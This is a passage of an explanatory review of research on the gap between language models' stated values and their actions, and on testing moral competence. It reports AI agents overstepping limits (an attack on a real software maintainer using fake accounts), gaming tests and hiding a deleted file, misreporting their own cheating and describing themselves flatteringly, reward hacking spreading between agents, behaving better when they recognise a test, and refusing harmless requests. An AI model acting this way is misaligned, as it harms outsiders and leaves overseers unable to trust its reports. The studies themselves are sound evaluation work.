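Model A's correlation is 1 even though all its predictions are ten points too low, because correlation ignores the overall level. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured over- and understatement separately. Model C's flat denial gives no information about where it is more likely to give in. Real models do this too, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted 0% for every subject.

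Even a perfect forecast would score below 1, because chance affects the measured rates. A model whose true rate is 30% will often show 20% or 40% on a sample of 20 questions. The researchers estimated the noise ceiling, the highest score this noise allows, by simulating two repetitions of each test and correlating them. They took the square root of that correlation, since a perfect forecast would have no noise of its own. If the two repetitions correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecast that scores 0.4 has reached half of it.

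The correlations exclude cases where the ceiling was too low or where a model never misbehaved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took no harmful action in any version of the blackmail and leaking scenarios. If such a model says it would never do these things, the statement is correct as far as the test can show, but it doesn't affect the correlations.

### What the forecasts were worth

The correlations below are averages over all the models and evaluations that remained.

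| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing its own measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model's answer after seeing the same record | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
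| Its answer about AI agents in general after seeing the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves after seeing the same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

What a model said about its values barely predicted how it acted. When the researchers described a situation as a conflict between two values and asked the model which mattered more to it, the forecast scored only +0.09. Seeing the exact test items helped most, but the typical score was still less than a third of the noise ceiling.

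The best forecast of a model's behavior came from measuring what other models did, without asking the model itself anything. The average covers results ranging from +0.89 for choosing the overvalued exam answer to −0.09 for breaking airline policy. Models tend to fail at the same exam subjects but break different airline rules.

Blandfort and Pawar put a number on the difference:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour ÷ noise ceiling)²

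If the correlation were 0.6 and the ceiling 0.9, for example, about 56% of the reliable variation would be particular to the model. The estimated share was about 4% for knowledge and about 97% for the airline tests. Self-knowledge would be most useful on the airline tests, because other models' results are almost no help in predicting a model's behavior there. But plain self-report on breaking policy scored +0.01, and showing the model the items raised the score only to +0.11. That result rests on seven policy situations per model, and the model saw only the start of a long exchange.

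### Why the question about AI in general is decisive

A model could describe its own behavior correctly without self-knowledge. Suppose it says that it gives in more often on ethics than on arithmetic, and it does. It could have learned from its training text that this is true of chatbots in general, just as someone who has read about jet lag can correctly predict being tired after a flight to Tokyo.

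To separate these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed only whom the question was about. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, asking about "you" should have worked better than asking about capable AI agents in general. It did not (+0.24 against +0.28), and the margin of error allows an advantage of at most about 0.03. Without this control, the +0.24 could have looked like modest evidence of self-knowledge.

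One objection is that a model might answer the general question based on its own tendencies, so that both questions draw on the same self-knowledge. If so, its answers should match its own behaviour much better than they match other models' behaviour. The correlations were nearly the same, at +0.27 for its own behaviour and +0.25 for other models' behaviour. The +0.35 correlation for other models' answers is weaker evidence, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their individual errors.

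The model's predictions may still be slightly informative. When it could see the questions, its predictions had a correlation of +0.12 with what it did, after allowing for other models' behaviour. That could come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions well.

The leading models' plain self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models' (a difference of +0.02), although a small improvement is possible. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so the retrained model was partly describing how it had acted before the training.

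### A flattering shift

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a lower rate when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. The difference averaged 0.15, so a model that expected agents in general to misbehave 40% of the time would typically predict 25% for itself. The difference fell to 0.09 when models saw the exact items.

Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. On the knowledge test, where a high score reflects well on a model, naming the model raised its prediction, so the result isn't just a habit of giving low numbers. The models' plain self-reports also fell below their own measured rates, by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on misusing forbidden tools, which means the models weren't simply better behaved than average and aware of it.

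### When stated values did match choices

Other researchers have found that stated values do predict behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies that found this in particular settings. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also reports a positive result and gives a reason why such results vary so much.

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get a model's stated preferences, they asked it to compare the values in pairs and ranked them by how often the model chose each one. To get its revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each option favoured different values, and ranked the values by its choices. They then correlated the two rankings.

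The result depended heavily on which answers the model could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side, its rankings correlated at only about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. A model that has no preference but must choose will pick arbitrarily, which adds noise to the ranking. Allowing neutral answers leaves only the comparisons on which the model takes a side.

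Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well instead lowered many correlations to around zero or below. Many models answered "depends" so often that too few choices remained to build a reliable ranking, so the low correlations don't show that the models' values had no influence. A researcher could report a strong link, a weak one or none for the same model, depending on the answer options.

The 0.7 is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's near-zero result for three reasons. First, ranking 16 values overall is a coarser task than predicting in which situations a model will misbehave. Second, choosing an option in a written dilemma is closer to stating a value than to acting on one, because the choice has no consequences. Third, Mahajan and colleagues did not check whether one model's stated ranking would have predicted another model's choices equally well. If nearly all models put truthfulness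 near the top and creativity near the bottom, both in their stated rankings and in their choices, any model's statement would seem to predict any model's choices.

Asking any chatbot about its values would be enough to learn what chatbots generally favour, but not to decide which of two models to trust with customer records.

### Values that go missing from advice

Giving advice is closer to acting than choosing between options is, because a user may follow the advice. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. They first asked a model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The model then wrote the advice, and another model judged which values the advice encouraged.

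GPT-4o's stated values predicted its advice better than chance, but not well. When it answered directly, the match between the two scored 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.30. The match for benevolence was close to random, even though benevolence was among the values GPT-4o endorsed most often.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Advice that never mentions a value counted as neutral on it, and a short, sensible reply can't promote every value its writer holds. On a separate measure of distance, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed on all ten values, GPT-4o's advice was 0.17 from its stated values. Reversals can therefore account for at most 17% of the comparisons. More often, the advice was silent or neutral where the model had taken a position, or took a position where the model had been neutral.

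Asking the models to reason before writing did not close the gap. In a comparison on 500 situations, it lowered the match for GPT-4o and two small open models and slightly raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power in its reasoning and then left them out of the advice. Having other models check and rewrite the finished advice worked better than having them correct the reasoning. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Gemini, the newest of the four, improved slightly, so the effect of reasoning may not carry over to current models.

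### Walking into a wall

A model can also fail to act on information it has represented correctly in tasks that involve no moral question. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model move through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. "Belief" here means the model's information about the grid, such as where it is and whether it has the key, which the researchers estimated from its internal activity.

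Researchers inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value it lost by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs. This gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first, so reasoning brought its moves closer to its beliefs. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved that way.

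This finding comes from one model in one small maze, and it isn't evidence about values. But nobody would call the model a hypocrite for walking into a wall it had just described, so a mismatch between words and actions is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

### Booking a bullfight

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models the tools to book trips. In one of 13 scenarios, a customer asks for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The options include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a night tour of the royal palace.

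Booking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time, and none of the models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided harm 19% of the time. The researchers then changed the instructions to tell the models they worked for a travel company with ethical values, including care for animals. The instructions did not rule out any particular booking, but the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

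The models evidently could take animal welfare into account, but seldom did so unprompted. This doesn't show that they broke their own principles, because Brazilek and colleagues did not ask them about their values. The researchers also made the harmful option the best match for the request, so a model that chose options only by how well they matched the request would do worse than chance. Respecting a customer's lawful wishes is also a value, and a human travel agent who dislikes bullfighting might still sell the ticket.

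The models were also selective, avoiding swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. They tended to be more careful about activities whose effects on animals get more public attention. A general statement such as "I care about animal welfare" would not have shown these differences.

### An attack that the model called harmful

The clearest mismatch between judgement and conduct came from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting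 incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the original run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. If it really had been misled about this, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From the same point, they either let the model continue with simulated internet responses or asked it about the maintainer and the limits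 of the task.

Adding information changed Mythos 5's answers but did not stop it from attacking. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, yet with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

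Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while each of the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly described the results it was getting as made up. Later Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test's purpose much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' conduct had improved.

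This failure differs from the one Blandfort and Pawar measured. The UK researchers asked Mythos 5 to judge the action, not to say what it would do, and its judgement was correct. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to forge a landlord's signature may likewise get the right answer without learning whether the same model would forge it if someone gave it the paperwork and a deadline.

### Cheating rates among fluent models

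A less dramatic test is whether agents cheat on ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes results for 20 models on 25 scenarios in which an agent could complete its task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives examples of cheating that include tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

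OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four models converse fluently, and a user who chatted with each for ten minutes would be unlikely to rank them correctly by how often they cheat.

Gray Swan's figures also show that a general theory of AI assistants leaves out large differences between models. If every model estimated that AI agents cheat in 15% of such tasks, the estimate would be about right for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, nearly 20 times the true figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and about a quarter of it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

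The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may not hold for other work. A model's conduct can also change quickly with the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. For such a model, neither "yes" nor "no" to the question "Do you cheat?" would be true in all circumstances, even if the model replied honestly.

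### Insincere, ignorant or inconsistent?

A statement is insincere only if the speaker knew better. Blandfort and Pawar tested models for such hidden knowledge with a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model saw a list of behaviours and reported only how many it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. Comparing counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour should have revealed what the model was unwilling to say. The resulting forecasts had zero correlation with actual behaviour. The researchers ran this check only on the six smaller models and four of the evaluations.

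However, models' answers about misusing forbidden tools depended on how the question was put. They denied everything when it was about a named model, but gave more informative answers about AI agents in general. The simplest explanation is that a model has learned both a rough picture of how AI assistants behave and a habit of describing itself favourably. Its denials would then be misleading, but it would not be lying about anything it knew of itself. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

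A model's false answer is harder to blame on ignorance when the question is about something it has just done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in an earlier round of AISI tests had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. If the record of the task was still in the conversation, those models gave a false account despite having the facts.

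Inconsistency fits the Mythos 5 case better than ignorance does. The model could reach the right judgement, but in many runs it apparently never raised the question while it was working. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

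The researchers also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than the other models, and every bad argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but people use such assistants too. A person who reasons this way isn't quite lying, but isn't just making a mistake either, since the mistakes all favour finishing the job.

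### The human gap

People also fail to act on their stated values, partly for similar reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about what makes people act, and that outside observers give much the same explanations. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when models described AI assistants in general instead of themselves.

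In the same year, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that attitudes predict behaviour better when the two are equally specific. For example, someone's view of swimming on Tuesday is a better guide to whether they will go than their view of health in general. Models' answers about themselves also predicted their behaviour better when the models saw the exact test items, but so did their answers about AI agents in general.

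Blandfort and Pawar did not give their test to people, so it is difficult to compare people and models directly. Still, people have advantages over most models. Someone who says "I don't lie to my friends" can remember times when lying was tempting, and so can the friends. A model usually has no record of its other conversations. When researchers supplied such a record, another model made better use of it than the model the record described.

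For people, a statement can also work as a commitment. An employee who has told colleagues that she never pads her expenses has a reason not to start, because they would notice. A model's statement in one conversation normally has no effect on the next. Mahajan and colleagues tried to create such an effect by putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. A few models then chose more consistently with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models.

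## How can an evaluation separate eloquence from moral competence?

A model can describe its values well and act on different ones, so some researchers have turned from asking models about their values to testing their moral reasoning. They need tests that a model can't pass by imitating moral reasoning in polished language. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities set out in Nature what such tests would involve.

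Their roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for the reasons that make them acceptable. Freire and colleagues trace the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know of their language from how they use it on a given occasion.

Suppose a father asks two advisers whether he may read his teenage daughter's diary. Both say no, one because it would betray her trust and the other because advice columns usually say no. If the daughter then goes missing and the diary might show where she is, the first adviser has a reason to reconsider, but the second may keep repeating the rule.

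### What Haas and colleagues proposed

The main obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of its wording. Well-known dilemmas appear all over the web alongside philosophers' discussions of them, so a good answer to one may be little more than a reproduction of those discussions.

Moral questions also have many dimensions, and a competent reasoner has to know which details count. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on Monday or Tuesday makes no difference.

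Moral norms also vary between cultures and areas of life, which makes moral competence harder to evaluate. Haas and colleagues think writing tests suited to different cultures may take a global effort. Freire and colleagues add that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, so it may be unclear whose competence a test is measuring.

The roadmap calls for adversarial tests, meant to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, which look for signs that the model bases its answer on the right considerations. An adversarial question should be new to the model and likely to prompt a stock reply. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son's partner. A model that relies on wording might associate the family terms with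 incest and condemn the arrangement for that reason, although no relatives have sex. There may be other, valid objections to the donation.

For a confirmatory test, researchers could take the question about lying to a spouse and change one detail at a time. The model's answer should change when the lie hides a party instead of an affair, and stay the same when only the day changes. A model could get one case right by luck, but getting hundreds right would be hard to explain unless it had some grasp of which details matter. Researchers also need to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

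Few earlier evaluations tested whether a model's reasoning supported its decision. According to *Position* (2026), a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts* found that even evaluations that examined a model's justifications mostly either checked surface features, such as consistency, or collected subjective ratings.

### Finding and weighing what matters

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues split moral reasoning into five tasks. They asked members of the public and six models to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. Other people then compared pairs of answers on each task without knowing who had written them.

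In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published datasets, every model did at least as well as the public on every task. GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features. Its score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 unpublished cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one only about 41% of the time. The models still matched people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. The published cases seem to have made it easier for the models to find what mattered, since a writer who uses a word like "steals" and omits details like the weather has already decided what is relevant.

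Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the judges. Style alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the models presumably wrote as smoothly in the second experiment as in the first. But the judges also rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Either training in ethics doesn't help with such cases, or untrained judges can't recognize the benefit, which would make their ratings of models doubtful too. The study also used only twelve cases, and its six models are now old.

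### Changing what should not matter

A stability test doesn't require anyone to judge how good a model's answers are. Researchers change a case in morally irrelevant ways and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, did this with 1,000 generated cases and eight recent models. They added irrelevant details, short emotional stories or unrelated chat histories, and asked each model to list the morally relevant features with and without the additions. A separate program turned each feature into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers compared these lists using cosine similarity:

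cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

The features that models listed with and without the additions had average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for answers to unrelated cases. A very small model's similarity fell to about the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the method can detect failure. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

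As the paper points out, a model could be stable without being sensitive by giving the same generic list for every case. The comparison with unrelated cases would detect this extreme version, because such a model would score 1 there too, but it wouldn't detect a model that consistently focuses on the wrong features of each case.

A model can also notice the same features and still reach a different judgement. The emotional stories came from an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues, who found that they could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both results could be right if the stories change how a model weighs the features but not which ones it notices, though the two studies also used different measures.

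*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested fairness by presenting the same dilemma in two versions, one that named a person's demographic group and one that left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the group wasn't named, and the increase persisted even when the model inferred the group correctly. A plausible explanation is that naming the group alerts the model that fairness is at stake.

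The largest instability appeared when models had to act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The study accepted either choice and tested only whether the model made it coherently. It used five versions of each scenario with the same facts, varied the severity in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times.

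At the same severity, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. Chance cannot explain a shift that large, since a rate based on 100 runs has a standard error of at most 5 points. No model was coherent across all three jobs.

Libert and colleagues also required monotonicity, meaning that as the leak gets worse, a model may switch from waiting to acting but should not switch back. These are minimum conditions, and a model that always ignored leaks would meet both. The 99-point shift is the largest they found, not a typical one, and three scenarios are too few to show how common such shifts are.

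### Rankings that go in circles

A model's preferences should also be consistent with each other. If it ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness, it should rank honesty above politeness. This property is called transitivity. Researchers test it by asking the model to choose between every pair of values, then counting the sets of three in which the choices form a circle. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular.

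In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a more demanding version of this test. His group wrote "ladders" of seven statements, or rungs, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last, such as saving more people. The models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The group then had the models choose between each rung and an unrelated statement 20 times. If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, it should choose rung 5 over the same unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses rung 4.

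In an invented example, the seven rungs win 2, 5, 8, 7, 12, 16 and 18 of their 20 comparisons. The fourth rung breaks the rising pattern by winning less often than the third. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model without the later stages of training scored 10%. Some of the remaining violations may be noise, since a drop from 8 wins to 7 could easily happen by chance.

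Fluent wording doesn't help a model here because the model only makes choices. But a model that consistently put profit above safety would have a perfectly transitive ranking. Lazar also says that nobody should expect a model's real conduct to follow its choices between such statements.

### Making a model defend each step

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested arguments by attacking them. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer and followed the same steps each time:

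1. The model reaches a verdict and justifies it.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule.
3. The judge adapts the standard objections to that type of argument. If a model says a nurse should lie to spare a patient distress, for instance, the judge might ask whether the lie would really spare it, or whether there is an honest way to do so.
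4. The model answers each objection.
5. Two judge models rate whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

Any verdict can score well if the model can defend it. The defences were mostly good, with 18.2% receiving the lowest mark on at least one measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of these failures, failing in 54.8% and 50.6% of their defences respectively, compared with 1.0% for GPT-5.4. Weakly supported defences were almost as long as strong ones (a median of 738 words against 767) but contained more hedging words such as "might".

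This makes the failures hard to interpret. A model loses marks for narrowing its claim after a good objection, but a thoughtful person might also narrow theirs. Henselmans and colleagues think the models were mostly evading commitment, yet they acknowledge that they can't tell from their scoring whether a concession was justified. Outright self-contradiction, which is easier to condemn, occurred in only 2.1% of cases.

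The researchers also applied the procedure to the reasoning that models produced before their verdicts, or to a summary where the developer supplied only that. Each model used different types of argument in its reasoning and its justification in at least a fifth of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning. The reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the justification, by around 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison was slightly uneven because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts.

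Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the results refute a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which an imitation should fail when someone challenges its steps. The results do not rule out the weaker version, because models have also read many answers to objections, and a skilled debater can defend a position without having reached it for the reasons given. Both judges were also among the nine models tested. Claude's low score does not look like favouritism, and GPT-5.4 judged Claude just as harshly, but outside judges would have been better.

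### The dispute over the scores

Researchers still disagree about how well models reason morally, partly because, as *Language Model Moral Competence* notes, tests define moral competence differently. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) produced the most ambitious of the pessimistic results. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a judge model checked which criteria each model's analysis met. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models scored 77.5% on average for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% for weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs.

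In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) replied that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models for checklists too, these contained most of what the philosophers had listed.

| Model | Score of its essay | Share of the philosophers' criteria covered by its checklist |
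|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also found flaws in the criteria. Some combined two requirements, and many required one particular line of argument, although the instructions for MoReBench called for criteria that most good answers would meet. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the flawed criteria, 44% of the total, and had a Gemini model check the changes. The average score for the same essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

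This is good evidence that the original scores were too low to take at face value, but weaker evidence that models reason well. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Zhu and Lazar suggest that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge, but the new criteria may also be so general that nearly any sensible essay meets them. The rewrite also raised the scores of both models involved in it.

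The checklists have a similar weakness. On 100 cases, the models' checklists contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Some of these points are part of reasoning well, but others come close to describing a well-written answer. On consequences, harms and benefits, the two sides were about even. Only the philosophers raised 917 of those points, and only the models raised 878.

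A checklist also can't show whether a model can weigh the considerations it names, which is where MoReBench had found the models weakest. Zhu and Lazar accept that testing whether a recommendation follows from the weighing would need another method. They also point out, fairly, that nobody had given philosophers the essay task, so the original score of 60% might be better or worse than an expert's.

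In another experiment, Lazar's group asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was justified, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between good and bad rules. Lazar attributes the refusals to the later stages of training rather than a lack of ability. That may be right, and it would tell developers what to fix, but a user who wants help with an absurd rule gets the same refusal whatever the cause.

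Lazar now thinks that models have almost solved spotting what matters morally in a written case. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper whose second experiment had pessimistic results, though he considers that experiment too small. The evidence from written cases increasingly supports his view, but most of the optimistic results come from his own group, and the results of Libert and colleagues suggest that the ability does not yet carry over reliably to action.

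### Testing the test

In any method that relies on judges, a human or model grading moral reasoning may be rewarding good prose. Evaluators can measure this directly by writing four versions of the same reply. Two follow a rule and two break it, and each pair has one fluent version and one plain one.

Imagine a letting agency whose chatbot must not give out tenants' addresses. A caller who says he is a former tenant's brother asks where she lives now. In two replies the chatbot refuses and offers to pass on a message, and in the other two it gives him the address. One reply of each kind is polished, and the other is plain. Judges see one reply each and rate its moral quality out of 10. These are invented average scores:

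| | Fluent | Plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | 8.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Breaks the rule | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Difference | 2.2 | 3.2 | |

Averaging the differences gives the value of each factor:

style = (1.4 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 1.9

conduct = (2.2 + 3.2) ÷ 2 = 2.7

Breaking the rule lowers a reply's score by 2.7 points, so the judges notice it. But fluent wording raises the score by 1.9 points, about 70% as much, even though it has no bearing on whether the tenant's address stays private. The scores therefore depend heavily on style. In a sound measure, style would have almost no effect and conduct would have a large one. Both conditions are necessary, because judges who gave every reply a 5 would also show no effect of style.

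The table also shows that good wording adds more to the score when the chatbot breaks the rule (2.4 points) than when it keeps it (1.4 points). As a result, the fluent reply that gives away the address scores only 0.8 points less than the plain one that protects it. A slightly more eloquent model could therefore outrank a model that behaves better.

The more ratings an evaluation collects, the closer to zero the style figure should be if style has no effect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and each version gets 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the style figure is 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2. A result of 1.9 would be far too large to be chance, while 0.2 would be compatible with no effect. The evaluators should also test many different rules, since judges might disregard style when a rule concerns privacy but not when it concerns fairness.

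If only the fluent refusal explains why privacy matters, judges would be right to prefer it, because it gives a better reason as well as better wording. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check that both refusals give the same reasons and make the same offer. All four versions should also match in length and have no typos, since Garcia and colleagues found that typos affect whether readers think a machine wrote the text. They should be equally courteous, because treating the caller decently is part of good conduct.

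Chatbot Arena's style control adjusts only for features someone has chosen to count, but a crossed test picks up the effect of any difference in wording between the versions. The crossed test measures the bias without removing it, so evaluators who find a large effect still have to change the judges or their instructions and run the test again. One option, suggested in *Discerning What Matters*, is to have a model rephrase all the answers in the same style before anyone rates them.

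Evaluators could also write a sound and an unsound argument for the same verdict, each in an eloquent and a plain version. This would help check whether the judges in MoReBench and in the experiments of Henselmans and colleagues score the reasoning or the style.

### What behavioural tests leave open

A model that had only learned the tone of moral advice could do well in a single conversation, but in these tests it would probably miss relevant details in a cluttered case, change its answer when the wording changed, or contradict itself under questioning. Developers can run the tests on any model without access to its internal workings.

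Behavioral tests are limited by the situations they sample. If a model handles 200 varied cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of cases). At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 15,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the conversations resemble the test cases, but people bring models problems that no test designer has thought of.

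Most of the tests also measure what Lazar calls analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons. Practical competence is being disposed to act on them. A model can have the first without the second. Mythos 5, for example, attacked a real project in ways that it called harmful when asked. Asking models to predict their own behaviour doesn't solve this problem. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Dilemmas about runaway trams and confidential letters are easy to recognise as tests, and making them more realistic reduces the problem but doesn't show that it has gone.

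Block's point about the lookup table applies here too, since behaviour alone cannot show which process produced it. Researchers can look inside a model for the considerations that led to its answer, but Henselmans and colleagues judge that these methods cannot yet confirm that the answer rests on the morally relevant ones.

### Does competence matter if performance is reliable?

One answer is that it doesn't need to. A patient waiting for a kidney needs the hospital's system to allocate organs fairly, and doesn't benefit from how the system reasons internally if the allocation is the same. Similarly, nobody asks whether a smoke alarm understands fire. If a model did the right thing in every situation it would ever meet, refusing to use it because it lacked moral competence could lead to deaths for the sake of a philosophical distinction.

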